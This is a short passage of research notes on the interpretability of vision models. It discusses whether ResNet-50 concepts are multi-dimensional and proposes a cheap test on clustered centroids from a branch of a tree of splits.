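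Fel, Kowal and Byun suggest in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that it is unsurprising for concepts to have two to four dimensions, because pictures are projections of a three-dimensional world. They also expect other kinds of model to need different assumptions. Nobody has reported the typical dimension of a concept in ResNet-50.

If many of ResNet-50's concepts have several dimensions, some of the near-duplicates among the Seoul group's centroids may be different varieties of one concept. One could check this with little computation by taking a branch of the tree of splits with, say, 20 final clusters, subtracting the branch's mean from their centroids, and measuring how many dimensions they span. If two or three dimensions account for nearly all the variation, it would make sense to show a person the whole branch as one concept, with exemplars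 arranged by their position within it.
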